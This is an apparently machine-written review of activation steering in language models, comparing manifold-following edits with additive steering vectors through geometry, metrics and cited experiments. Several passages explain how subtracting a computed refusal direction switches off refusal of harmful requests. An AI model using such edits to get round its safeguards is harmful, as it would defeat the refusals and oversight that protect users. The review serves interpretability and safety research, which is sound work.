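# Does Keeping Steering Interventions on the Activation Manifold Preserve Coherence and Safety?

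## Steering, activation manifolds and how both are measured

Activation steering changes what a neural network does by editing the numbers it computes while it runs, without changing its weights. Researchers use it mostly on language models, for example to make a model more truthful or more likely to refuse a request, and it takes far less computation than retraining. The common method adds one fixed list of numbers to the network's internal state. That often works, but at high strength it tends to badly degrade the text, and it can change how a model handles dangerous requests even when that wasn't the aim. A popular explanation is that the edit pushes the network into internal states that no ordinary input would produce. If so, the remedy would be to keep the edited state among those that ordinary inputs do produce, which are called the "activation manifold". Whether that explanation holds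 depends a good deal on what "manifold", "distance" and "coherence" mean, and papers use all three words in more than one sense.

### The residual stream and the additive edit

Most language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and pass them through a stack of layers. An activation is the vector, or list of numbers, that the model computes for each token at each layer. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model used in many steering experiments, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation.

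*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how these vectors are related across layers. Each token starts as an embedding, a vector that the model looks up for it. Every layer then reads the current vector, computes an update from it and adds that update to it. The vector at any depth is therefore the sum of the embedding and all earlier layers' updates, and this running sum is called the residual stream. An update stays in the sum unless a later layer removes it, so a single edit at a middle layer can affect every layer after it.

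An additive edit works like the output of one extra layer. At a chosen layer it replaces the activation h with

h + αv

where v is the steering vector and α sets the strength. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, point out that this amounts to changing the layer's bias, a constant that the layer adds whatever the input. So the edit takes no account of where h was to begin with, and most objections to it start from there.

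The vector v comes from contrasting examples. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes two standard recipes. Activation Addition runs a single pair of prompts through the model, subtracts one activation from the other, and adds the difference at one token position. Contrastive Activation Addition, or CAA, averages over many pairs and adds the result at every position during generation:

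v = (1/N) Σᵢ (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻)

Here hᵢ⁺ is the activation on the i-th example that shows the behaviour and hᵢ⁻ is the activation on its opposite. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, used multiple-choice prompts that are identical up to the final answer letter, so that most of what the two activations share cancels out when one is subtracted from the other. Averaging the differences then reduces the effect of peculiarities in single pairs. The number of examples varies a lot. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, built a sycophancy vector from 900 examples and a corrigibility vector (for willingness to accept correction) from 204. The method rests on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space.

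α is hard to interpret on its own because the scale of the residual stream varies by layer and model. Raj therefore divides the length of the added vector by the average length of an activation at that layer. If activations average 20 units and v is 4 units long, α = 2 gives a relative strength of 0.4. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, set strength in the same relative way and found that the added vector often needs to be at least as long as the activation, which helps explain why people worry about unnatural states.

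### What "on the manifold" can mean

The manifold hypothesis holds that activations from ordinary inputs occupy only a thin, possibly curved part of the space of all possible 4,096-number vectors. Xu and colleagues formalize this by assuming that there is a low-dimensional set M such that, for inputs the model handles stably, the activation lies within a distance ε of M with probability at least 1 − δ. They separately assume that the rest of the network decodes an activation less reliably the further it lies from M. The first assumption doesn't imply the second, because activations could cluster near M even if distance from M isn't what degrades the text.

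In the strictest sense, an activation is "on the manifold" if it belongs to the support of natural activations, the set of vectors that ordinary inputs can produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) calls an edited activation divergent when it falls outside that set. The paper defines the set separately for each class, so an activation that is natural for one class can be divergent for another.

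In a more practical sense, an activation is on the manifold if it lies in a high-density region, where natural activations are common. *In-Distribution Steering* (Vogels, Wong and colleagues, 2025) models the activations from prompts that show the target behaviour, and counts an edited activation as in-distribution if its distance from the mean of those activations is below the 95th percentile.

Other work fits a surface to the activations. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked a model questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. They compressed the activations to 64 dimensions, averaged them over all questions with the same answer, and fitted a smooth curve through the seven averages, one for each day. For days of the week, the curve forms a closed loop.

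These senses differ even on simple data. A 95th-percentile cutoff excludes about one in twenty natural activations, even though all of them belong to the support. The weekday curve runs through averages, and single activations scatter around them, so nearly every real activation lies slightly off the curve. The stretch of curve between Monday and Tuesday may not match any real question.

The two measures also conflict more sharply on the loop. If the seven weekday averages are spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1, their overall mean is the centre of the circle. A density estimate that uses only the mean and the spread gives the centre a distance of 0 and each weekday a distance of about 1.41, so the centre counts as the most typical point even though no weekday average lies near it. Measured against the curve, the centre is a distance of 1 away. A straight-line edit from Monday to Thursday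 passes close to the centre, so whether it "left the manifold" depends on which measure the experimenter picked.

### Metrics, geodesics and pullbacks

A metric is a rule for measuring the length of a small step at each point of a space. Adding up the steps gives the length of a path, and the shortest path between two points is called a geodesic. Under the flat, or Euclidean, metric, geodesics are straight lines, and Wurgaft and colleagues treat ordinary steering as movement along these lines. They also define a metric that assigns greater length to steps where natural activations are rare, so the shortest path bends to stay where they are common. Manifold steering moves activations along this path.

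A pullback metric measures a step in one space by the change it causes in another. Suppose F maps an activation to the model's output probabilities. The Jacobian J of F is a table of slopes, one for each pairing of an output with an activation coordinate. A small step s in activation space moves the output by about Js, and the squared length of that movement is sᵀJᵀJs. Hence the metric is

G = JᵀJ

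Take an activation with two coordinates and an output with two. The first output moves 3 units for each unit of the first coordinate, the second output moves 0.1 units for each unit of the second coordinate, and nothing else interacts. Then J has 3 and 0.1 on its diagonal, and G has 9 and 0.01. A step of length 1 along the first coordinate has pullback length √9 = 3. The same step along the second has length √0.01 = 0.1. The two steps are equally long in activation space and differ thirtyfold in effect. (Geodesics in this toy case are still straight, because the slopes are the same everywhere. In a real network the slopes change from place to place and the paths can bend.)

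If the second slope were 0, a step in that direction would have zero length under G, however far it moved the activation. Real models have many such directions, because the activation has thousands of dimensions, while the output for a question with seven possible answers has only a handful. Wurgaft and colleagues add a small constant to G to keep those lengths above zero. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) also uses a pullback. It measures differences between outputs by the Hellinger distance and trains an encoder to approximate the result. The Hellinger distance is, up to a constant factor, the ordinary distance between the square roots of the probabilities.

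G = JᵀJ is defined without reference to the distribution of natural activations, so an activation far outside the natural range can still count as near if the output barely changes. Experiments are needed to find out whether paths that are short under G also stay where natural activations are dense.

### Estimating distance from the manifold

Nobody can list every activation that ordinary inputs produce, so researchers work from samples. The main estimates differ in what they miss:

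- Mahalanobis distance measures how far an activation lies from the mean, relative to how much natural activations vary in each direction: d(h) = √((h − μ)ᵀC⁻¹(h − μ)), with μ the mean and C the covariance. A shift of 2 units counts as 1 where the standard deviation is 2, and as 20 where it is 0.1. Vogels and colleagues compute it after principal component analysis, which keeps only the directions of greatest variation, because distances in thousands of dimensions carry little information.
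- The residual after principal components is the part of an activation that the retained directions cannot rebuild. It catches the movement that the compressed Mahalanobis distance ignores. An extreme move within the retained directions escapes it.
- Fréchet distance compares two sets of activations by their means and covariances, so it cannot judge a single edit. Luo and colleagues, using 50,000 activations a side, found that two samples of real activations already differ by 0.22 on a one-billion-parameter Llama model and by 2.60 on an eight-billion one. A raw score means something only next to that floor. Nor can this measure tell the weekday ring from a filled disc with the same mean and spread. The Earth Mover's Distance, which Grant and colleagues use, can: it asks how much mass has to travel how far to turn one set into the other.
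- The loss of a generative model assumes no shape in advance. Luo and colleagues mixed noise into a billion activations and trained a network to separate the two again. An activation on which such a network makes unusually large errors is probably unlike its training data. The score is only as good as the network, though. The best one they trained on the one-billion-parameter Llama model, itself 3.3 billion parameters in size, generated activations at a Fréchet distance of 0.53 from real ones, still above the floor of 0.22. For the eight-billion model the distance was 5.93, against a floor of 2.60.

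### Scoring coherence and safety

Perplexity is the easiest measure of coherence to compute. It is low when a language model assigns high probability to each next token, and Vogels and colleagues use it to measure plausibility. But incoherent text can also have low perplexity if it repeats itself, because repeated phrases are easy to predict. One steered output in Luo and colleagues' examples repeats "the determination of the method for the determination of the method".

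A language model acting as a judge can catch such loops. Luo and colleagues had one grade fluency and the presence of the target concept separately, on a scale of 0 to 2 in one experiment and 0 to 100 in another. Any method looks coherent if it hardly steers, so separate grades are useful for comparing methods at equal fluency.

Xu and colleagues make a similar distinction between preference (how far the model leans toward a concept) and utility (whether the output does the task at all). Their example of low utility is the restaurant review "food food wonderful ??? service 19% ##". They compute utility from the total probability the model gives to a matched pair of answers, one for the concept and one against it. This method doesn't need a judge, but a good answer that is worded differently gets no credit.

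Benchmarks measure competence rather than style. Raj tracks accuracy on MMLU (academic knowledge), ARC-Challenge (science questions) and HellaSwag (everyday continuations), and accepts a steering strength only if the lower 95% confidence bound on the worst of the three shows a loss of no more than 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. Raj found that settings that passed this strict test could still damage abilities the three benchmarks don't cover.

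Measuring safety requires two error rates. The harmful compliance rate, which many papers call attack success rate, is the share of harmful requests the model answers. The false refusal rate is the share of benign requests it refuses. A model that refuses everything has a harmful compliance rate of zero, so neither rate is much use alone.

Steering that only makes the text incoherent can look like a safety failure or a safety success, depending on the scorer. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) searched outputs for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" and separately used a classifier, Llama Guard 2, to flag unsafe content. Gibberish contains no apology, so the phrase search counts it as a failure to refuse. It also contains no usable instructions, so a content classifier would probably pass it as safe. Li and colleagues avoid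 this ambiguity by giving their judge a separate label for incomprehensible responses.

Test sets differ too. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) balances its test set so that the unsteered model gets exactly half of each kind of request wrong. Its percentages therefore can't be compared with raw rates reported elsewhere.

The refusal direction comes from the same subtraction as any other steering vector:

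r = (mean activation on harmful requests) − (mean activation on harmless requests)

Arditi and colleagues computed a candidate r from 128 requests of each kind, at every layer and at each token position between the user's instruction and the reply. They kept the candidate that was best, on held-out requests, at causing refusals when added and stopping them when removed. To remove it, they subtracted the component of the activation h along r, which gives h − r̂(r̂ᵀh), where r̂ is r scaled to length 1. In each of 13 chat models, they found a single direction that did both.

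Describing refusal as a single direction is a simplification, however. Joad and colleagues computed separate refusal directions for 11 sets of requests, including unsafe, impossible and underspecified ones. The cosine similarity between directions was typically only 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Adding any of them still raised refusals of harmful and benign requests in much the same way, but removing them had less uniform effects. Removing the safety direction left refusal rates of roughly 0.3 to 0.5 on impossible or incomplete requests.

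### Where the three positions part

Wurgaft and colleagues hold that steering should follow the activation manifold, because a straight line passes through regions where the model's outputs become unnatural. Raj takes a more conservative position, still adding a vector but looking for a better direction and a moderate strength. A third position, which draws on Grant and colleagues, is that an edit should be judged by the downstream computation it triggers, and that distance from the manifold is at best a warning sign.

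Researchers disagree about how much curvature matters at the steering strengths people use. On a gently curved manifold, a short straight step stays close to the surface, so following the manifold and adding a vector produce nearly the same edit. *Curveball Steering* (2026) reports that its non-linear method is most effective where curvature is high. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, gives some support to both sides. Vectors worked more reliably when the contrast pairs pointed the same way and the two classes separated cleanly, which favours choosing the vector well, but Braun attributes the failures to behaviours that no straight direction approximates.

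The papers also disagree about why steered text becomes incoherent. A strong edit usually makes a large change to the activations and also moves them off the manifold, so an experiment has to separate these two effects before it can show that either one causes the incoherence.

Grant and colleagues distinguish harmless divergence, which later layers ignore, from pernicious divergence, which activates hidden pathways (units or directions that are inactive on natural activations). *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) objects that distance from the manifold cannot tell the two apart. Grant and colleagues recommend reducing divergence but warn that this lowers the risk of activating hidden pathways without eliminating it.

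The disagreement matters most in practice for safety. Harmless requests also produce natural activations, so an edit could in principle move a harmful request's activation into the region that harmless ones occupy, staying on the manifold throughout, and still switch off refusal.

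## The case for following the manifold

In the earlier example of seven weekdays spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1, Monday and Thursday are 154.3° apart. Halfway along the straight line between them, the activation is only cos(77.1°) = 0.22 from the centre. It is 0.81 from Tuesday and 1.22 from Saturday, which is on the far side of the circle. Halfway along the arc through Tuesday and Wednesday, it is 0.45 from Tuesday and 2.00 from Saturday.

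Near the middle of the straight path, all seven days are at fairly similar distances from the activation. To see how that could affect the output, suppose the rest of the network gives each day a probability proportional to e^(−2d), where d is its distance from the activation. Halfway along the arc, Tuesday and Wednesday together get 78% of the probability and Saturday gets 2%. Halfway along the straight line, Tuesday and Wednesday get 41% and Saturday gets 9%. In this example, the straight path spreads probability more evenly across the days at its midpoint, even though its endpoints clearly represent Monday and Thursday.

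People who want steering to follow the manifold think many of its failures come from ignoring the geometry of the model's activations. Goodfire, an interpretability company where much of this work comes from, made this case to a general audience in May 2026. Its *The World Inside Neural Networks* says that steering vectors work robustly when a concept's geometry is linear, and otherwise either do nothing or make the model incoherent. Wurgaft and colleagues blame the brittleness, incoherence and side effects of additive steering on treating a curved space as flat. They don't think editing activations is inherently unreliable, and they write that the problem of steering changes "from finding the right direction to finding the right geometry".

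The argument is weaker for short moves. Halfway along the straight line from Monday to Tuesday, the activation is still 0.90 from the centre, only 0.10 inside the circle.

### One curve for activations and one for outputs

Wurgaft and colleagues tested the idea on Llama 3.1 8B with four sets of addition questions: 49 about weekdays, 84 about months, 48 about letters of the alphabet and 909 about people's ages. They recorded the activation at the last token of each question at layer 28 of 32, choosing a late layer so that the model would have finished computing the concept's geometry. They then reduced the activations to 64 principal components and averaged them into one point, or centroid, per correct answer. The activation manifold is a cubic spline, a curve made of joined cubic pieces, that passes through every centroid. It closes on itself for weekdays and months and stays open for letters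 and ages.

They used a similar procedure for the outputs. For each question, they recorded the probability of every possible answer, with all remaining tokens grouped as "other". They averaged these distributions by correct answer and took the square root of each probability, so that straight-line distances correspond to Hellinger distances. They then fitted a second spline, the behaviour manifold.

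For weekdays, this second curve is also a loop. When the answer is Friday, the model gives Friday most of the probability and spreads the rest over nearby days such as Thursday and Saturday, so neighbouring days have similar output distributions.

Before steering, the team checked whether answers that are far apart on the activation curve are also far apart on the behaviour curve. The correlation between the two sets of distances was between 0.89 and 0.999 across the four tasks. Straight-line distances between activations predicted distances on the behaviour curve less well, with correlations from 0.36 for ages to 0.89 for weekdays.

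These correlations are suggestive, but the steering experiments are better evidence. Both curves pass through the answers in the same order, so distance along each curve grows with the number of steps between two answers, which accounts for part of the correlation. The correlation of 0.999 for ages may show little more than that consecutive ages are fairly evenly spaced on each curve.

### Steering along the curve and across it

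For each pair of answers, Wurgaft and colleagues compared two paths between the same two centroids, h₀ and h₁. Linear steering takes the straight line,

π(t) = (1 − t)h₀ + t h₁

where t runs from 0 to 1. Manifold steering interpolates between the positions of the two centroids on the curve, u₀ and u₁, and then uses the spline s to turn each position back into an activation:

π(t) = s((1 − t)u₀ + t u₁)

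They placed 50 points on each path, inserted each point into the network while it processed 16 questions, and recorded the answer probabilities. Probability moved smoothly from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday to Thursday along the curve, but along the straight line it jumped between days that aren't neighbours, an effect they call "teleportation". Near the middle of some straight paths, unrelated tokens together got more probability than any single answer.

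To measure this, they computed the Bhattacharyya distance, −log Σᵢ√(pᵢqᵢ), from each output distribution p to the nearest distribution q on the behaviour manifold. This distance is 0 when the two distributions are identical. They added it up over the 50 points and called the total the output energy. Manifold steering had lower output energy in all four tasks, by a factor of about 2.8 on average.

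The totals are sums over 50 points. Dividing by 50 and undoing the logarithm gives a typical overlap between the steered output and the nearest natural one, where 1 means identical. For weekdays, the overlap is about 0.98 on the straight path and 0.99 on the curved one. That average gap is small, though an average can hide much lower overlap in the middle of the path. The gap is much bigger for ages, with an overlap of about 0.76 on the straight path and 0.90 on the curved one.

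The two methods also differ in how much of each question's activation they change. Manifold steering changed only the 64 retained components, while linear steering replaced the entire activation with a point between two averages, discarding everything specific to the question. This could account for some of the extra energy on the straight path, but the experiment can't separate its effect from that of the path's shape.

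### From outputs back to activations

In a second experiment, Wurgaft and colleagues worked in the opposite direction, from behaviour to activations. They picked a path along the behaviour manifold, for example from Thursday's output distribution to Sunday's, and searched for activations that would make the model produce each distribution on the path. The search started from the straight line and did not use the fitted activation curve. If the shape of that curve affects the model's behaviour, the path found by the search should bend towards it.

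The path found by the search followed the manifold-steering path to a degree. R² measures the fit, and is 1 if the first path lies exactly on the second. The table gives the results of all three tests, with the curved or optimized path first and the straight line second.

| Task | Correlation with distance on the behaviour curve | Output energy | R² in the reverse test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 / 0.89 | 0.34 / 0.93 | 0.77 / 0.42 |
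| Months | 0.89 / 0.53 | 0.36 / 1.09 | 0.75 / 0.32 |
| Letters | 0.999 / 0.71 | 2.42 / 6.95 | 0.78 / 0.23 |
| Ages | 0.999 / 0.36 | 5.21 / 13.49 | 0.47 / 0.24 |

This is probably the most interesting result in the paper, because nothing forces a search over outputs to rediscover the shape of the activations. Two details weaken it. The R² score covers only the directions in which the manifold-steering path extends, so it misses any departure in other directions. And for months, letters and ages, the team penalized activations of unusual length to keep the search from drifting into what they call a "high-norm shortcut basin". This suggests that activations well away from the curve can also produce natural-looking outputs, so following the manifold may not be the only way to get them.

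### Three geometries

Wurgaft and colleagues describe linear steering, manifold steering and the reverse search as shortest paths under three different metrics:

- The flat metric is G = I, the identity matrix.
- The density metric is G(h) = I / (a·e^(−E(h)) + b), where a and b are positive constants and the energy E(h) is low where natural activations are common and high where they are rare.
- The pullback metric is G(h) = J(h)ᵀ g J(h) + εI, which is the earlier JᵀJ with a metric g on the outputs (Hellinger in these experiments) and a small constant ε.

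The weekday circle shows how the density metric bends the shortest path. Suppose a = 1 and b = 0.01, and e^(−E) is 1 on the circle and 0 everywhere else. A step on the circle then has about its ordinary length, and a step off the circle counts as 10 times longer. The arc from Monday to Thursday has length 2.69. The straight line has length 1.95 under the flat metric but about 19.5 under the density metric, so the arc is much shorter. The arc would be shorter even if off-circle steps counted only 1.4 times as much as steps on the circle, since the break-even ratio is about 1.38. From Monday to Tuesday, the arc is only about 3% longer than the straight line under the flat metric, so the break-even ratio is about 1.03.

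The central claim is that the density metric, derived from activations, and the pullback metric, derived from outputs, give roughly the same paths. The evidence for this is the reverse test. The experiments didn't compute shortest paths under either metric. Manifold steering follows the spline, on the argument that a shortest path under the density metric would do the same. "Roughly the same" is a fair description for letters, where R² was 0.78, but it overstates the match for ages, where R² was 0.47.

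### A grid learned from the prompt and a car on a hill

The model learned the order of weekdays and ages in training. To test a structure it could not have learned there, Wurgaft and colleagues assigned ordinary nouns such as "film" and "rain" to the squares of a 5 × 5 grid and gave Llama a random walk of 2,048 words across it. Earlier work had shown that after a long enough walk, a model's activations come to match the layout of the grid and the model predicts words from neighbouring squares. The team fitted a curved sheet to the activations, with one coordinate for rows and one for columns.

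Steering along one coordinate moved the model's predictions vertically and barely changed their horizontal position, and steering along the other did the reverse. Straight paths again made the predictions jump. Distances along the activation sheet had a 0.99 correlation with distances along the output sheet, compared with 0.90 for straight-line distances. For a 9 × 9 grid rolled into a cylinder, the correlations were 0.99 and 0.81. This is good evidence that the geometry reflects what the model is currently tracking, because the words' usual meanings are unrelated to their places on the grid.

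The other extension was a small network trained to predict the next video frame in Mountain Car, a simulation of a car in a valley. The network's activations for different car positions form a curve that folds back on itself, so two distant positions can have nearly identical activations. When the researchers steered along the curve, the predicted car rolled smoothly up the hill. When they steered along a straight line, the car became blurred or ambiguously placed and then jumped to its destination. Goodfire attributes this to "voids" in activation space that the model can't handle, and says some straight paths also cross a valid activation for a different position, which makes the car appear at that position.

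The pictures are convincing, but the distance correlations, 0.99 along the curve and 0.06 for straight lines, are less so. The network outputs images, so the team had to construct its "distribution over positions" themselves. They computed it from the distance between an activation and the points of the fitted activation curve, using the same e^(−2d) rule as the weekday example above, so behaviour measured this way is bound to track that curve.

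### Beliefs about a list of numbers

Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, found a related problem in a setting where linear steering looks more like ordinary practice. They gave the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 a long list of numbers drawn from a normal distribution. The model has a separate token for every whole number from 0 to 999, so its next-token probabilities directly show the distribution it predicts. After about 100 numbers, the mean and standard deviation of its predictions closely matched the true values.

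The researchers collected activations for means from 300 to 700, all with a standard deviation of 100, and found that they form a curve. They then tried to move the model's predicted mean from 300 to 500. The linear method took the difference between the average activations for 700 and 300 and added half of it to each activation. By the time the predicted mean reached 500, the spread of the predictions had become much too large. Moving the activations along a spline through the averages shifted the mean while keeping the standard deviation close to 100.

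The straight edit therefore had an unintended effect, but it is less clear whether it also moved the model outside the set of natural activations. Sarfati and colleagues also ran lists whose mean switched from 300 to 700 after 1,000 numbers. The model's predicted mean adjusted quickly, but the predicted spread widened and took about 300 tokens to settle. The model therefore produces broad, uncertain predictions even without steering. The straight edit may have moved it off the curve for a standard deviation of 100 and into a state of uncertainty that also occurs naturally.

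The same experiments suggest that mapping a full manifold would require many samples. The team fitted one curve for the mean and another for the standard deviation, but adding the two together did not accurately predict activations for other combinations of mean and standard deviation. At least for these two properties, steering both requires sampling them jointly, and the number of combinations grows quickly with each added property.

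### Finding the geometry without labelled answers

The spline method requires the correct answer to every question and the arrangement of those answers. This information is easy to get for weekdays but hard to get for most things people want to steer. Other methods avoid this requirement. Luo and colleagues correct steered activations with a diffusion model, *Curveball Steering* bends the path with a kernel method, and work on image generators has long computed geodesics in latent space. Two recent attempts use the pullback metric.

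The first is *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, which uses the same four tasks and the same layer. It trains an encoder, a small network that compresses activations, to place two activations far apart when they lead to different output distributions. Individual prompts don't need labels, but the researchers do supply the list of possible answers, such as the seven weekday names. They then search for the shortest path under the encoder's metric. For weekdays, they also computed the path under the exact pullback metric, which took several minutes of GPU time per pair instead of about 30 seconds. The two paths differed on average by only 0.2% of the distance between their endpoints, so the encoder's metric appears to be a good substitute on that task.

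The learned path did better than the alternatives when there were few possible answers and worse when there were many. Its output energy was 0.0085 on weekdays, against 0.101 for the better of the straight line and the spline, and 0.046 on months, against 0.112. It did worse than the better alternative on letters (0.035 against 0.023) and much worse on ages (0.53 against 0.19). But it always moved the model more firmly to the target. On ages, it ended with 79% of the probability on the intended answer, compared with 14% for the other two methods. A method that barely moves the model can easily score well on naturalness, so the learned path's worse scores on letters and ages are partly a result of steering harder.

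The control conditions in this study bear directly on the main experiment of Wurgaft and colleagues. The straight line and the labelled spline both changed only the 64 retained components, which removed the mismatch in how much each method overwrites. The curve's 2.8-fold advantage then disappeared, and the two methods' energies were almost the same: 0.1014 and 0.1011 on weekdays, 0.112 and 0.115 on months, 0.026 and 0.023 on letters, and 0.188 and 0.208 on ages.

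That doesn't refute the original result, because neither method steered well in this setup. On the weekday task, each reached the target answer in only 29% of pairs, and a weekday was the model's top choice at fewer than 5% of points along the way, so comparing them is unlikely to reveal much about the best path. The learned path replaced the whole activation, so its advantage has the same kind of confound in reverse. The published energies therefore don't show how much of the benefit comes from the curve. To measure that, someone would need to run all three paths with the whole activation replaced each time.

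Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, take the metric from the network itself, with no curve to fit. Their starting point is that the cost of an edit is how much it changes the model's predictions. They measure that change by KL divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they separate. For a small edit s,

KL ≈ ½ sᵀGs, with G = JᵀHJ

Here J is the Jacobian from the edited layer to the final one, and H captures how sensitive the next-token probabilities are to the final activation. Let q be the direction in which the score for the target concept rises fastest. Of all edits that raise the score by an amount ρ, the one that disturbs the predictions least is

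s = ρ G⁺q / (qᵀG⁺q)

where G⁺ is a generalized inverse of G. If G is the identity, this reduces to a step along q, which is the choice a flat metric implies.

In the earlier two-coordinate example, G has 9 and 0.01 on its diagonal. With q = (1, 1) and ρ = 1, a step along q is (0.5, 0.5) and disturbs the predictions by ½(9 × 0.25 + 0.01 × 0.25) = 1.13. The formula's optimal step is about (0.001, 0.999) and disturbs them by 0.005. Both steps raise the concept score by the same amount, but the optimal step disturbs the predictions about 225 times less because it goes almost entirely in the direction that the output barely responds to.

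Wang and colleagues tested three grammatical changes, such as turning "run" into "runs" or "running". With each method, they steered until the target form reached the same probability, then measured how much the predictions for all other words had shifted. Contrastive Activation Addition, the standard averaged steering vector, shifted them 1.4 times as much as FishBack on GPT-2 Small, 2.2 times as much on Llama-3-8B and 1.8 times as much on Qwen3-8B (all medians). To isolate the effect of the metric G, they also ran their own procedure with G replaced by the identity. This version shifted the predictions 1.30, 1.79 and 2.45 times as much as FishBack on the same three models.

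These figures are for every tested layer of GPT-2 Small and for the early and middle layers of the two larger models. At the deepest layers tested in the larger models, about three quarters of the way through, the flat metric did not do significantly worse. In the weekday experiments, which edited an even later layer, the arrangement was still strongly curved. The two findings are compatible because FishBack corrects the direction of each local step, while the spline corrects the overall route between distant points.

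FishBack is strong evidence that straight-line distance poorly predicts an edit's effects. It gives much less support to staying among natural activations, because G, like any pullback metric, does not depend on where those activations lie. In the two-coordinate example, the better edit is also the longer one (1.00 against 0.71).

### Midpoints, endpoints and single words

In the weekday experiments, the straight and curved paths both begin and end at averages of natural activations, so they differ only in between. But when adding αv produces gibberish, it is usually because α is so high that the endpoint itself is unnatural. On the circle, adding twice the Monday-to-Thursday vector to Monday lands 2.93 radii from the centre. The curved path can't overshoot in this way, because continuing past Thursday leads to Friday.

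A method that can't overshoot is safer by design. Ordinary steering also adds the same vector to every activation, wherever it starts, which is a further problem that these experiments leave out. Adding the Monday-to-Thursday vector once to Tuesday, for example, gives a point 1.76 from the centre. But people often increase the steering strength because they want more of a behaviour than the model normally shows. A curve through natural activations may contain no point where the behaviour is that strong, and then following the curve means accepting a weaker effect.

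It is also unclear what a good midpoint should be. The energy score rewards outputs close to a curve through the average answer distributions. Halfway between Monday and Thursday, Tuesday or Wednesday therefore counts as natural, while an even split of probability between Monday and Thursday counts as unnatural, even though a model could reasonably give that output to an ambiguous question. Passing through the values in between makes sense for an ordered concept like age, but someone who only wants the answer to be Thursday can go straight to the endpoint, where the two methods give the same result.

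The largest gap is between these tasks and the ones that motivate the debate. Each language experiment scores the model's predictions for a single next token. None generates a paragraph and checks whether it is fluent, relevant or correct, so they don't measure the kind of coherence that matters to someone using a steered chatbot. Wurgaft and colleagues name refusal, sycophancy and persuasion as untested, and write of the geometry of sycophancy "were it to exist". They are also unsure whether a single manifold is the right object for such behaviours, which might involve several structures at once or movement over time.

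Others hope to extend the approach. *Belief manifolds and how to steer along them*, an independent project, identifies evaluation awareness, a model's belief about whether it is being tested, as the target of most interest. For weekdays and ages, the researchers knew the right arrangement of answers before they fitted a manifold. Refusal has no agreed ordering, and a model can refuse a harmful request, partly answer it or redirect it in many different ways, so anyone who wants to steer along a refusal manifold will first have to show that one exists.

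## The case for adding a well-chosen vector at moderate strength

Computing a refusal vector takes two sets of prompts and a subtraction, and doesn't depend on showing that a refusal manifold exists. Applying it takes one vector addition per token. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) compares steering with fine-tuning and prompting. Steering leaves the weights unchanged, so it may avoid the forgetting that fine-tuning can cause, and it adds nothing to the prompt, so it takes less compute to run than prompting with worked examples. Methods that follow a manifold also avoid retraining the model, but they first require collecting enough activations to fit a surface or learn a metric.

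Defenders of additive steering think its frequent failures usually come from a poor vector, the wrong layer or too much strength. Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, argue that a useful single vector often exists and that the hard part is finding the layer and strength at which it works. If they are right, incoherent output at one layer and strength is weak evidence against the method.

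### Concepts as directions

*Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) quotes a two-part version of the hypothesis from Chris Olah of Anthropic. "Composition as addition" means that a model represents several concepts at once by adding their vectors. "Intensity as scaling" means that a longer vector along a concept's direction represents more of the concept, or more confidence that it is present.

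If both parts are true, adding a vector should work. Suppose the later layers measure a concept by the score w·h, where w is a fixed vector. After the edit, the score is

w·(h + αv) = w·h + α(w·v)

so it rises by the same amount wherever h started. If the score is the log-odds that the concept appears in the output, and w·v = 1, a model that starts at 20% goes to 40% at α = 1, 65% at α = 2 and 83% at α = 3. Plotted against α, the probability forms an S-curve.

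The same formula explains how steering can go wrong, without assuming a manifold. The score for another concept, with its own vector u, changes by α(u·v), which is zero only if u and v are perpendicular. Models probably represent more concepts than they have dimensions, so many directions overlap slightly. The resulting side effects grow with α and are worse if v points partly in the wrong direction.

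*Time in the Residual Stream* (2026) reports a response of this shape for temporal horizon (short-term versus long-term). The experiment raised the steering coefficient from 0 to 1 in ten steps and measured the effect with a probe (a small classifier) at the final layer. A two-parameter S-curve fit the probe's output almost exactly, with a median R² of 0.99999 over 468 fits. A logistic probe produces this curve when the final activation moves in a straight line at a steady rate, so the later layers seem to have passed the edit on almost linearly. However, the probe doesn't measure how steering affected the text.

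Other evidence is less favourable. In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla decomposed steering vectors for 950 concepts with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into a large dictionary of features. The feature for the matching concept appeared among the top 20 at most 0.4% of the time, which was not significantly better than chance. Either the vectors steer without representing the concept, or the autoencoder's features are a poor standard for judging this.

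*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for LLM Steering* (Gao, 2026) proposes a different geometry because the same vector can work on one sample and fail on the next. Some of that variation would occur even if the linear hypothesis were true. In the example above, a prompt that starts at 1% instead of 20% reaches only 7% at α = 2, so the same edit looks like a failure. But researchers also find samples on which steering has the opposite of the intended effect, and differences in starting probability can't explain those.

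### Which behaviours a vector can steer

Braun's finding that agreement among the contrast pairs and separation of the two classes predict reliable steering came from 36 multiple-choice behaviours on Llama 2 7B Chat. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended it to six newer models and 38 datasets. They measured steerability as a slope: how fast the model's preference for the wanted answer rises as the multiplier on the vector increases. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio,

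SNR = ‖μ‖² / (Tr Σ⁺ + Tr Σ⁻)

where μ is the steering vector and the two traces are the total variances of the positive and negative activations. If μ is 4 units long and each class has a total variance of 8, the ratio is 1. Doubling the standard deviation of both classes cuts it to 0.25.

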